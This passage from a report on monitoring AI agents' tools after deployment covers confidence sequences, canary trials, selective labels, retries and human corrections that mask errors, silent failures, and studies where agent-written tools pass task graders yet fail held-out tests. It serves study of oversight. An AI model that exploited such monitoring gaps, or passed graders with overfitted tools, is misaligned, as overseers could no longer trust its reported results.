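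A confidence sequence extends the idea from one suspected failure rate to all possible rates. It is a range of plausible failure rates that the company recalculates after each outcome, with a 95% chance that every range in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary confidence interval offers 95% for only one range at a time. The stronger guarantee requires wider ranges. In the formulas that Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian use for comparing whole distributions, continuous checking needs about 4,100 observations to reach the precision that a single check reaches with 1,000.

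### Comparing live use with the original tests

The calculations so far assume that the company knows how often sound tools fail. Usually it has only an estimate from the tests that led to approval. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow for uncertainty on both sides. Their rule takes a cautiously high estimate of the error rate before deployment, adds a tolerance that the operator chooses, and compares the total with a cautiously low estimate of the error rate in use. The alarm goes off when

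lower bound in use > upper bound before deployment + tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check it continuously. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one simulation, 1,000 test cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the original error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. An alarm therefore required evidence that the error rate in use was 7.5 points above the measured rate. Testing more cases before approval would reduce this uncertainty and make later correction faster, a benefit that a company could easily overlook.

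The tolerance also keeps the rule from raising an alarm over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted images, counting a 10-point increase in the error rate as harmful. Several distortions that looked bad to a person hardly affected the network. Only moving the digit within the image, arguably the mildest change to the human eye, consistently set off the alarm. An alarm based on how unusual the inputs look could easily have gone off for the harmless distortions and missed the shifted digits.

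The rule is slow to detect a tool that works well for a long time and then breaks, because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. Suppose a tool fails on 1% of its first 10,000 calls and on 10% after that. If the alarm requires an average above 6%, it cannot go off until another 12,500 calls have produced 1,250 failures. One remedy is to start a new test at every point in time and raise an alarm when any of them does. This gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With tests at the 5% level, it guarantees only that the average wait before a false alarm is at least 20 observations, so a busy library would have to use a far stricter level.

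### Canary trials at Netflix

A canary makes comparison easier because the old and new versions run at the same time. Netflix randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to a copy of the old one, so a holiday or a network problem affects both groups. Lindon and colleagues compare the full range of results instead of the averages, because a new version might leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making a few users wait a very long time, which Netflix's engineers regard as a serious fault.

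The test stops and rejects the new version once the data show that the two versions differ in a harmful direction. It also stops, and accepts the new version, once the data show that any difference is smaller than a limit the developer has chosen. Without the second rule, the test of a sound version might never end.

Lindon and colleagues report two cases. In one, films took longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The median delay had grown by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the fall in successful starts after 11 seconds. The previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more for each. Netflix chose these cases as demonstrations, so they don't show how often the test misses a fault.

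Netflix could act within seconds because its users start films constantly. Few agent tools have that much traffic. By the paper's formula, ruling out any difference above five percentage points at 95% confidence can take up to about 52,000 observations from each version. A tool with 500 calls a day, split evenly between old and new, would need about seven months to collect that many. This is the worst case for a very general test, and a simple comparison of failure rates would finish sooner. Even so, Netflix's speeds are a poor guide for a small library.

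Existing data can shorten the wait. Lindon, Ham and colleagues adjust each device's result for its performance before the trial, which removes some of the variation between fast and slow devices. When they applied this at Netflix, the adjusted test needed half as many observations on average. A tool library could similarly adjust for how hard each invoice is to read, if it had a record of how the old version did on similar ones.

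### When outcomes arrive late or never

Netflix knows at once whether a film has started. The invoice company may not learn of a misdated payment until a supplier complains weeks later, and it never learns of some failures. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule still controls false alarms when correct answers arrive late and in batches, but it can't raise an alarm before those answers arrive.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan try to detect when a model in use starts making more large errors, without knowing the correct answers for the new cases. They trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then used cases with known answers to choose a cut-off above which the second model flags a probable large error. In use, an alarm goes off when the share of flagged cases rises too far above the share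 of large errors in the original data.

The second model can predict errors poorly and still produce useful flags. On four public datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but with some cut-offs, fewer than 20% of the flags were mistaken. The flags caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. The researchers also simulated a change by gradually adding kinds of cases they had mostly left out of the training data. The share of mistaken flags then usually stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

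False alarms stay under control only if the second model doesn't wrongly flag harmless cases more often in deployment than before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, but an operator can't check it without the correct answers. The second model can also miss errors. If it flags 40% of large errors, a rise of ten percentage points in those errors looks like a rise of about four. A second model trained only on American invoices would be unlikely to flag 03/04 on a British one.

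*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) tests monitoring over decades of lending, using models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people repay early and a model's predictions are suddenly too low, but it may still be just as good at telling which borrowers will do so. Xu separates the two issues by taking the number of early repayments each month as given. If about 300 of 20,000 loans are repaid early, the monitor checks whether they are the ones to which the model gave high scores. Each month's result becomes a multiplier, as in the gambler's game, and setting the alarm at 20 again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

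The data covered 1.3 million loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. Xu began the final test in January 2016. The monitor for the overall number of repayments first raised an alarm two years later. The multiplier test for whether the scores still picked out the right loans never raised one. A different monitor, which restarts every month to look for a change, raised an alarm in April 2018 for a model that nobody had retrained since 2015. Nobody knows exactly when the loans began to behave differently, so these dates don't show how long detection took, but they suggest that a model checked against monthly outcomes can go unchallenged for years.

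Xu also examined a standard measure of how well the model ranks loans. For a model retrained every year, between 70% and 78% of the measure's monthly variation appeared even in simulations where the link between scores and repayments never changed. A team that investigated every dip in the measure would mostly find noise. For the tool library, the parallel question is whether a rise in failures comes from a harder mix of invoices or from a tool that has become worse on invoices of the same difficulty.

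### How much harm comes before correction

The evidence needed for a decision and the delay in acting on it together determine the harm. Let *k* be the number of failures the company needs to see before it acts. Let *p* now be the tool's failure rate, λ its calls per hour, and τ the hours that pass between a failure and its report plus the hours needed to withdraw the tool. The *k*-th failure happens after about *k*/(*p*λ) hours. Agents go on calling the tool for another τ hours, and those calls produce *p*λτ more failures. The expected total is

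*k* + *p*λτ.

With a failure rate of 10% and 1,000 calls an hour, the first three failures occur in about two minutes, but a two-hour delay allows another 200. A canary that receives 1% of the traffic cuts those 200 failures to 2 but lengthens the wait for the first three to three hours.

| Share of traffic | Time to three failures | Failures during the delay | Total failures | Time until withdrawal |
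|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 minutes | 200 | 203 | 2 hours |
| 10% | 18 minutes | 20 | 23 | 2.3 hours |
| 1% | 3 hours | 2 | 5 | 5 hours |

The 10% canary prevents almost 90% of the failures and adds only about 15 minutes, so it is attractive unless each failure is expensive. But a canary cannot reduce *k*, because the company needs the same evidence at any level of traffic. For mild defects, *k* is the larger part of the problem. Gathering the same evidence takes about four failures on average from a tool that fails on 10% of calls, but about 27 from one that fails on 2%.

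The formula also assumes that the canary continues until there is enough evidence. If the company ends the 1% canary after one hour, the tool will have handled about ten calls, and a defective tool has a 93% chance of failing fewer than three times and going into full use. A longer trial delays sound tools, however. Collecting 300 clean calls takes 30 hours at 1% of the traffic, compared with 18 minutes at full traffic, and most agents work without the new tool in the meantime.

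The company can use the formula to decide where to focus. In the example with full traffic, halving the number of failures needed would prevent one or two failures, while halving the delay would prevent 100. For a busy tool with a serious defect, automatic withdrawal therefore helps far more than a better test. For a rarely used tool, a better test helps far more, because people have time to respond between failures. If only one failure in ten reaches the company, *k* rises from three failures to 30, and anyone who can falsify the reports can raise it further.

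The formula does not work when some failures do far more harm than others. If one failure permanently deletes a customer's records, the company cannot accept even one, let alone wait for three. Such a fault may also be too rare to appear in a trial. If it occurs once in 10,000 calls, a canary of 300 calls will miss it 97% of the time, but full use at 1,000 calls an hour will trigger it about every ten hours. The expected harm may be large even though the company will have no failures to count until it is too late. The company therefore has to restrict irreversible actions in advance, as Lonkar advises, and it needs another way to judge how much use a clean record justifies.

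### Reasoning from a clean record when failures are rare

For rare, severe failures, most of the early risk comes from the chance that the approval was wrong. Suppose a sound payment tool sends money irrecoverably to the wrong account once in a million calls and a defective one does so once in a thousand. For a newly admitted tool, the risk per call is

0.977 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.023 × 1/1,000,

or about 24 in a million. Some 23 of the 24 come from the 2.3% chance that the gate admitted a defective tool. Making sound tools even safer would barely change the total.

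*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies this reasoning to aircraft and other critical systems. Suppose regulators are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and that if they are wrong it fails at most once in a thousand. The risk on the next use could then be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the approved figure. Safe operation lowers this bound, but slowly. If regulators are initially 80% confident that the failure rate is no more than one in 100,000, they need 1,000 uses without an accident before they can put the risk below one in 10,000.

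To use Bayes' rule in full, an assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing any outcomes. The library example avoided this by assuming that tools come in only two kinds. When there are few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of these starting probabilities can decide the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then finds the least favourable result among all the sets of starting probabilities that fit those beliefs.

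When there are no failures, the worst case puts all the doubt left by the review on a failure rate just above the company's limit, because a tool with that rate is the hardest to tell from a good one. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that a payment tool fails less than once in 1,000 calls. If its review left it 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000, it needs about 750 calls without a failure. If the review left it only 10% confident, it needs about 5,200. The ordinary calculation, which ignores the review, requires about 3,000.

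Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. A maker that is already 90% confident that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles of driving, compared with RAND's 275 million. One that is only 10% confident needs 476 million. A good review can replace much of the evidence from use, but only if the confidence in it is justified. Unless the company has a basis for the 90%, such as records of how often its past approvals were wrong, the number is a guess. If that guess is too optimistic, the company will require less evidence when it should require more.

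### Widening use step by step

Companies often respond to this uncertainty by limiting use at first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this practice confidence bootstrapping. Limited confidence justifies limited use, and safe use adds confidence that justifies wider use. To calculate how fast use can expand, they ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable limit. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon.

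Suppose the company is 90% confident that a tool in its library has no fault that could cause an irreversible error, but doesn't know how often such a fault would cause one. Before any calls, the chance that the tool ever causes such an error could be as high as 10%. After 1,000 clean calls, the worst-case chance is 0.4% over the next 100 calls, 2.6% over the next 1,000 and 7.3% over the next 10,000. These chances are below 10% because a fault that causes errors often would probably have done so already, and one that causes them very rarely probably won't do so soon.

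If the company accepts a risk of 3% at each stage, it can let the total number of calls double from 1,000 to 2,000 and then to 4,000. Jumping from 1,000 to 10,000 calls would exceed that risk. The horizon is a number of calls, so the company reaches it sooner when more agents use the tool. Bishop and colleagues make this point about cars, saying that a maker can control the risk by limiting how fast its fleet grows.

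Aviation gives a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators can't get enough evidence to predict decades of safe flight, but at first they need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in perhaps the first six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes much the same for self-driving cars, and adds that makers probably could not afford to repeat full-scale road trials before each periodic software update.

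Updates are a serious difficulty for agents' tools too, because past evidence concerns the old version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target. If its maker is certain that a new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further miles. If the maker is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed in total. The first version needed fewer because a direct review had already left its maker 90% confident, while the new version has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse. This is another reason to send edited tools back for review.

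Moving an unchanged system to a new setting raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a self-driving car completes 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. That alone gives 84.4% confidence that the car meets its safety target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from a somewhat harsher old setting raises the figure only to 89.9%, and the benefit of adding more levels off. So 1,000 clean calls on American invoices should give the company some confidence in a tool's work on British ones, but much less than 1,000 clean calls on British invoices would.

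### When the log lacks detail

All these calculations depend on the log of past use, and a log can be accurate but too vague. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is, and some logs record that it failed but not in which way.

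Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference while the monitor has no failures, but it can matter greatly after just one. In one comparison, an assessor who knew the type needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain the lost confidence as one who didn't. With weaker starting beliefs, an assessor who knew the type could never regain it. A good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of error, so a single error of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can't take this into account, so a method meant to be cautious gives an optimistic answer. The figures come from worst-case calculations with illustrative targets, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't carry over to other systems.

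The library should record what went wrong in each failure, so that an unreadable page and a payment to the wrong account do not both appear as "error".

Salako and Muhammad also dropped the assumption that outcomes are independent. If the assessor doubts that assumption at all, a growing record of successes first raises confidence and eventually lowers it, because a very long clean run begins to look like a sign of easy conditions. The date tool could build such a record from months of American invoices, and if the log omitted the supplier's country, a reviewer could not tell from it that the tool had yet to process a British invoice.

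## What runtime outcomes do not show

Even if everyone reported honestly and the log included the supplier's country and the type of every failure, there would still be gaps in what the invoice company knows. The log would have no entries for the tools that the gate rejected. It could list a task as a success after two failed attempts, and it would rarely show whether a tool or the agent calling it caused a failure. It would also still count the date tool's unnoticed misreadings as successes.

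### Tools that the gate rejected

For every 1,000 submissions, the gate in the running example rejects 80 defective tools and 45 sound ones. Nobody uses those 125 tools, so nobody learns which were defective. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in machine learning, but medical researchers had described a closely related problem, verification bias, by 1983. If doctors send only suspicious cases for a definitive test, they can't learn from the results how many sick patients looked healthy.

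Running tools in deployment can therefore reveal false accepts but not false rejects, so a company that adjusts its gate only in response to failures will tend to make it stricter. With the stricter gate considered earlier, users would encounter half as many defective tools, but the 135 extra sound tools it rejected would not appear in any log.

Collecting more outcomes from accepted cases may not correct a wrongful rejection. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) study rules that accept every case above a fixed score, as a bank might do with loans. They prove that if the first rule wrongly rejects a worthwhile group, a new rule can look optimal on the accepted cases and still reject that group. Rejecting the group again doesn't lower the new rule's measured performance, because the measurement includes only accepted cases.

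Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose starting data left out everyone who had repaid in one group, which made up 15% of applicants. The lender retrained its model over 12 periods, adding the outcomes of the loans it had made. In one setting, it approved 0.3% of the group, compared with 59.8% when the starting data were unbiased. The lender would have had trouble noticing because the model ranked a random good borrower above a random bad one 79.9% of the time in the data the lender had collected, compared with 67.9% in an unbiased sample of applicants.

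### Admitting some doubtful items on purpose

A company can learn about its false rejects by admitting a few items that its gate would have rejected. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payments company Stripe does this with payments that its fraud model would block. In his illustrative figures, the model flags 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets through a random 5% of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each of these payments represents 20 flagged ones, so the model has flagged about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 legitimate ones. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to be flagged, so the model catches about 89% of fraud.

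Stripe's refined version lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none that look obviously fraudulent. Stripe then weights each payment it let through by the inverse of its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 1% chance counts as 100. Manapat suggests treating the fraud this allows as a budget, perhaps $10,000 a month.

If the invoice company admitted a random 10% of its rejected tools, it would add about eight defective tools and four or five sound ones per 1,000 submissions. To estimate what share of its rejected tools are sound, to within about nine percentage points, it would need to try about 100 of them, which would take 8,000 submissions. It could limit the harm by giving these tools very little traffic, as in a canary release.

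Random admission is slow to reveal mistakes about rare kinds of tool. Chien and colleagues point out that if a wrongly rejected group makes up 1% of rejections, and the lender accepts 1% of rejections at random, only one rejection in 10,000 produces evidence about the group. The invoice company would need 80,000 submissions to get one such case. In the simulated lending, random acceptance at this rate raised the group's approval rate only to 14.9%. Random acceptance can also harm borrowers, since someone who gets a loan by chance may be unable to repay it.

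A company can sometimes observe what would have happened if it had approved something it rejected, without actually approving it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) does this for an automated cryptocurrency trader by recording what the market did after the trader rejected a deal. Similarly, a company that rejected an invoice tool could run it on copies of real invoices without paying anyone. This would work for a tool that reads dates, because a clerk can check its answers, but less well for one that negotiates with suppliers, because their replies would depend on what the tool had written.

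A gate can get stricter over time without being biased. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when to stop accepting a single kind of item whose success rate is unknown. Early acceptances provide information as well as immediate benefits, so accepting items that look slightly unprofitable is worthwhile. As evidence accumulates, further information becomes less valuable, and the required success rate rises towards the break-even point. Once acceptance stops, no new evidence arrives, so the decision is permanent. This policy is best if future benefits count for less than present ones, but if only the long-run average matters, the best policy never stops accepting altogether. The invoice company should worry if its standard is rising because it can see only one kind of mistake, but not if it has learned more about a kind of tool.

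### When the gate changes what people submit

Agents whose tools fail review may write later ones differently, in which case last quarter's outcomes describe tools that nobody submits any more. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem in a lender that keeps retraining its model while applicants' credit scores change in response. Earlier theory showed that if the lender sees everyone's outcomes and applicants don't respond too strongly, retraining settles on a model that is optimal for the population it creates. The paper shows that a lender who sees only accepted applicants' outcomes can end up as far from that model as the range of possible models allows.

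Their counterexample works even if applicants don't react to the lender's model. Every applicant would repay a loan, but the model accepts only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. The lender has repayment data only for that 10%, all of whom repay, so retraining strengthens the rule. With data on everyone, retraining would have led the lender to accept all applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model against the worst plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. They estimate the plausible range from accepted applicants with similar features, assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. In simulated lending with 100,000 applicants per round, this method came closer than the other methods tested to the model that full data would produce. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds barely helped.

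The method still needs a limit on how quickly repayment rates change between similar applicants, which the lender can't estimate from accepted cases alone. An expert could set the limit, or the lender could estimate it by accepting some applicants at random. Valdrighi and colleagues used 2,000 random acceptances in one test. Their estimate was almost twice the true value, but the model's loss (its average prediction penalty) rose by only 0.001 from 0.336. The results come only from simulated lending, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents' tools. It is also much less clear which tools count as similar.

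### Errors that retries and corrections hide

An approved agent or tool can look better than it is because something else repairs its mistakes. Suppose an agent fails on 30% of attempts but may try each task three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail on 0.3³ = 2.7% of tasks, so a log of final results shows 97.3% success. Counting attempts makes the problem visible, because the agent needs an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² = 1.39 per task.

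| Attempts that fail | Tasks that fail in the end | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |

If the failure rate per attempt doubles from 10% to 20%, 1,000 tasks produce only seven more final failures but 100 more failed first attempts. A company that counts failed first attempts will notice the change much sooner. Retries also use computing time, so a rising computing bill can be a warning, as it can with merged code.

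Real attempts are rarely independent, because a task that an agent fails once is probably hard. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a test of how well models diagnose agents' failures, cites a study of multi-agent systems in which rerunning the system repaired only 6.9% of failures. If an agent failed 30% of tasks on its first attempt and each retry had a 6.9% chance of success, 26% of tasks would still fail after three attempts, compared with 2.7% if the attempts were independent.

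Canale and Soulis's own data also support this, though less strongly. Their agents, mostly small models, failed outright on 124 of 792 first attempts at simulated office tasks. In 78 of those cases (63%), the agent failed again in at least one of two further attempts. If every attempt had failed independently at the overall rate, the figure would have been about 29%. Retries therefore probably hide fewer failures than the simple calculation suggests, and they hide the most when failures are random, as with a dropped network connection.

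People hide errors in the same way when they fix an agent's work before anyone counts it. If a clerk notices that the date tool has turned April into March and corrects it, the log shows a correct payment. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and models how it affects trust. The model gives each agent a trust score *S*, based on its results before correction. New results pull the score towards the agent's true success rate at a rate η. As old results lose relevance, the score also drifts back towards a starting value *S*₀ at a rate δ:

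d*S*/d*t* = η(true rate − *S*) − δ(*S* − *S*₀).

The two effects balance when

*S* = (η × true rate + δ × *S*₀) / (η + δ),

which is a weighted average of the true rate and the starting value. In Azevedo's example, the true rate is 0.80, η is 10, δ is 2 and the starting value is 0, so the score settles at 0.667. If the company observed the agent a tenth as often, the score would settle at 0.27. A cautious scheme can therefore distrust a good agent merely because nobody uses it much.

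Azevedo then adds a reviewer who catches 70% of errors. Repairing 70% of the missing 0.333 gives a delivered quality of 0.90. The masking index is the ratio of delivered quality to the agent's own score, 0.90/0.667 = 1.35, so the agent looks 35% better than its own results justify. But some of that gap comes from the pessimistic starting value rather than the reviewer. With the true rate of 0.80 and the same reviewer, delivered quality would be 0.94 and the index about 1.18.

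Masking also makes a decline in the agent's performance hard to see. If the agent's true success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.50, delivered quality would fall only from 0.94 to 0.85, provided the reviewer could keep up. The clearest sign would be the reviewer's workload, since there would be 2.5 times as many errors to fix.

Azevedo recommends recording every result before and after correction, and basing the agent's authority on the uncorrected result. A company that can't assess all work before correction could assess a sample. Support for the model comes from simulations that share its assumptions and from one partly reconstructed software-delivery workflow with 2,400 items. In the simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results alone gave agents 36% too much authority. In the workflow, the review stage scored 0.62 before correction and 0.90 after it, which gives an index of 1.45. The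 model is a good guide to what a company should record, but it provides little evidence of how much masking occurs in practice.

### What caused a failure

A record of uncorrected results shows that something went wrong, but usually not why. The cause may be the tool, the agent that called it, an unreadable scan, or a task too hard for any available tool.

A better tool can have a higher failure rate because it is given harder work. Suppose a new reading tool fails on 10% of scanned invoices and 1% of clean ones, while the old tool fails on 15% and 2%. The new tool is better at both, but agents use it mainly for difficult work, so 80% of its invoices are scans, compared with 20% for the old tool. Its overall failure rate is therefore 8.2%, against 4.6% for the old one, and a rule based on overall failure rates would demote the better tool.

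Giving both tools the same tasks removes this distortion. On an even mix of scans and clean invoices, the new tool would fail on 5.5% and the old one on 8.5%. If running every task twice costs too much, the company can assign tasks to the two tools at random. Either way, it needs many runs, because an agent may fail at a task once and complete it the next time with nothing changed. Using the same method to compare agents that have a tool with agents that have none would show whether the tool is worth keeping.

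Such comparisons measure a tool's average effect. To investigate one failure, the company can replay the run with a single element changed. Canale and Soulis do this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. They restore the system to its exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the same agent continue alone. They repeat this five times, then do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo and subtract the placebo's success rate. Without the placebo, they could mistake a lucky success for evidence that the diagnosis was right. When they restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded.

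Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failures that had recurred in repeated attempts. They gave each model the whole record, told it that the run had failed, and let it change one action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo. The lowest-scoring, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3 points, or 47.4 when it could reason for longer. The sample was too small to rank the models reliably, and every model failed to fix the same five failures. These scores are not directly comparable with the 14.2% of decisive steps that Zhang and colleagues' best method found, because that method had to name the step that experts had marked, whereas Canale and Soulis accept any change that makes the run succeed.

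In one 44-step run, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email. After each rewrite, at least four of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed the last refund instead, and replay showed that this diagnosis made matters worse. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo.

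A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the root cause. As Canale and Soulis note, an agent might skip the refund policy at step 5 and pay the wrong amount at step 40, and changing either step could fix the run. At the invoice company, engineers might get the right payment by replaying the run either with a corrected date tool or with an instruction to the agent to check the supplier's country first. Replay can rule out changes that make no difference, but the company would still have to decide whether the tool or the agent was supposed to handle British dates.

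It also requires a system that engineers can restore exactly, which is possible in a simulation but not after a real supplier has been paid. Canale and Soulis tested a narrow set of failures, with 41 of the 62 coming from one small model.

### Wrong results that look normal

The models diagnosed runs that were already known to have failed, but the company often does not know that a run has failed. In a second test, models followed recorded runs step by step without seeing how they ended, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 30.6 points in this test, compared with 45.2 points when it diagnosed the same failing runs afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between the two tests.

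A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error. In the 44-step run, the system returned "ok" for the faulty email and for the agent's final report that it had finished. The researchers detected the failure only because they had generated the task and knew the correct result. Researchers have also measured silent failures in tools that agents make.

An error rate may leave out many of a tool's failures. The date tool reads the month first, so it stops with an error on British invoices when the day is above 12, as it is on 221 dates in a 365-day year. On another 12 dates, such as 5 May, the day and month are the same number, so the tool is right by luck. On the remaining 132, it returns a wrong date with no error. If invoices are spread evenly over the year, the error log contains only 63% of the tool's failures on British invoices.

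An engineer who sees those errors might change the tool to read the day first whenever reading the month first is impossible. The tool would then get all 221 of those dates right but still get the other 132 wrong. The errors would disappear from the log, and the company would have no other warning that the 132 dates were wrong.

To find such failures, the company has to check some results that look normal. Suppose British invoices account for 2% of calls. About 0.7% of all calls then silently return a wrong date, and the company must check about 410 random calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Seven are enough if it checks only British invoices, but it has to suspect them first. As a compromise, the company could reasonably check new suppliers and unusual formats often and everything else occasionally. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it weights each checked result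 by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Stripe does with payments.

Whoever checks the date should read it from the invoice before seeing the tool's answer. A clerk who sees only "4 March" has no reason to doubt it.

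## Experiments with tools, skills and repairs that agents produce

The date tool is a made-up example, but real tools can fail in the same way. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, collected 222 tools that agents had written while solving tasks and ran each one on inputs the agents had never seen. They found that 215 of the tools failed every test of the ability they were supposed to provide.

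### Tools that fit only one example

In this experiment, an agent works through a fixed sequence of 11 tasks and keeps any tools it makes until the end. The first three tasks only introduce tools that the researchers supply. The next two need an ability that none of those tools has, such as decoding an unfamiliar binary file format, so the agent has a reason to write its own. Two more need the same ability, one requires several tools together, and one tests whether an earlier ability still works. The last two contain malformed or extreme inputs. The main results come from eight such sequences, with 51 tasks that a program can mark.

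Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some agents made no tools, some stored written hints instead, and three groups made tools by different methods. The simplest method was to write a function once and keep it. Another added a round of diagnosis and rewriting, and the third added a decision about whether a new tool was needed. On average, the groups completed between 29% and 36% of the tasks. The agents that made no tools completed 34%, so toolmaking gave no clear benefit.

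Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran the three toolmaking groups again and saved the code so they could examine the tools themselves. They tested each tool on 10 to 22 inputs, using tests they had written before any agent made a tool. None of the 138 tools from the first two methods passed any test, while 7 of the 84 tools from the third method passed at least one.

A test that nearly everything fails may be faulty, so the researchers wrote reference versions of all 16 abilities by hand, and these passed every test. While writing them, the researchers found and fixed two test cases that no program could have passed, but this didn't change any agent-made tool's score. One tool that Haiku wrote for checking records also passed all of its tests in each of three repeated runs, so the tests were not all too hard for Haiku.

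An agent writes a tool using data from one task, so the tool may fit that data without doing the general job. The automatic marker checks only the answer to the task. In a separate run with a larger model from Anthropic's Sonnet series, agents scored 95% on a sequence while relying on a decoder that failed all of its held-out tests. Similarly, the date tool's success on American invoices doesn't show that it works in general.

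The study shows that a completed task is very weak evidence that the tool behind it works. But the figure of 215 in 222 is not a false-accept rate for a serious gate, because no independent test stood between these tools and the library, and the marker was already rejecting about two-thirds of the agents' answers. Some of the failures were also visible, since the tools crashed on about half of the extreme inputs. The experiment was a pilot that cleared the library after every 11 tasks and used one small model from 2025, and better models presumably write better tools.

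### Reuse as a warning sign

Tasks that reused tools failed often, as expected if most of the tools are defective, but the difficulty of the tasks seems to explain much of the failure. In the toolmaking groups, the task failed about two-thirds of the times an agent reused an existing tool. The rate was about the same, 18 of 27, for agents that made no tools and could reuse only the ones the researchers supplied. Agents that stored hints failed 27 of 36 times. A company that blamed a tool whenever a task using it failed would therefore demote many sound tools. These counts overstate the amount of independent evidence because the three repeated runs were nearly identical, so 18 of 27 is closer to 6 of 9.

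Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose three alarms for a tool library in use, none of which they tested:

- *Silent rot*: agents keep completing their tasks, but a reused ability scores lower on held-out tests than it did in the previous release.
- *Reuse trap*: agents reuse tools more often, but a smaller share of those uses ends in success.
- *Regression delta*: an agent solves the first task that needs an ability, then fails a later task that returns to it.

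The silent-rot alarm would have missed nearly all the bad tools in the paper's own experiment, because a tool that scores zero from the start can't get worse. Requiring a minimum score on held-out tests would solve this, but a company that has such tests should be running them at the approval gate anyway. The reuse-trap alarm could also go off just because the tasks had become harder. Regression delta looks more useful because it compares the same ability before and after a change, which helps identify the release that broke it. It would still need repeated runs.

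### What one more test input can do

A gate that runs the artifact should do better than one that checks only a finished task, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for repairs to programs after an update to the software they depend on. Some updates change a program's results without causing an error. In one of the paper's examples, a priority level that used to print as "Priority.HIGH" now prints as "3". In another, a sum becomes slightly more accurate and no longer matches the totals stored in a ledger.

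The researchers built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In the main experiments, each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so they could run every possible repair, judge it against hidden requirements, and count exactly how many wrong repairs each release check would let through. A check that used only typical inputs released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote after reading the update's release note, reduced this to 6.5%, while the share of correct repairs rejected stayed at about 1%.

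At those rates, if 10% of submissions were defective, 4.4% of the invoice company's library would be defective under the weaker check and 0.7% under the stronger one.

| Wrong repairs examined | Released with typical inputs only | Released with one edge input added |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible repair on the menu | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Same, for 15 changes new to this study | 47.1% | 6.1% |
| Whole programs by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
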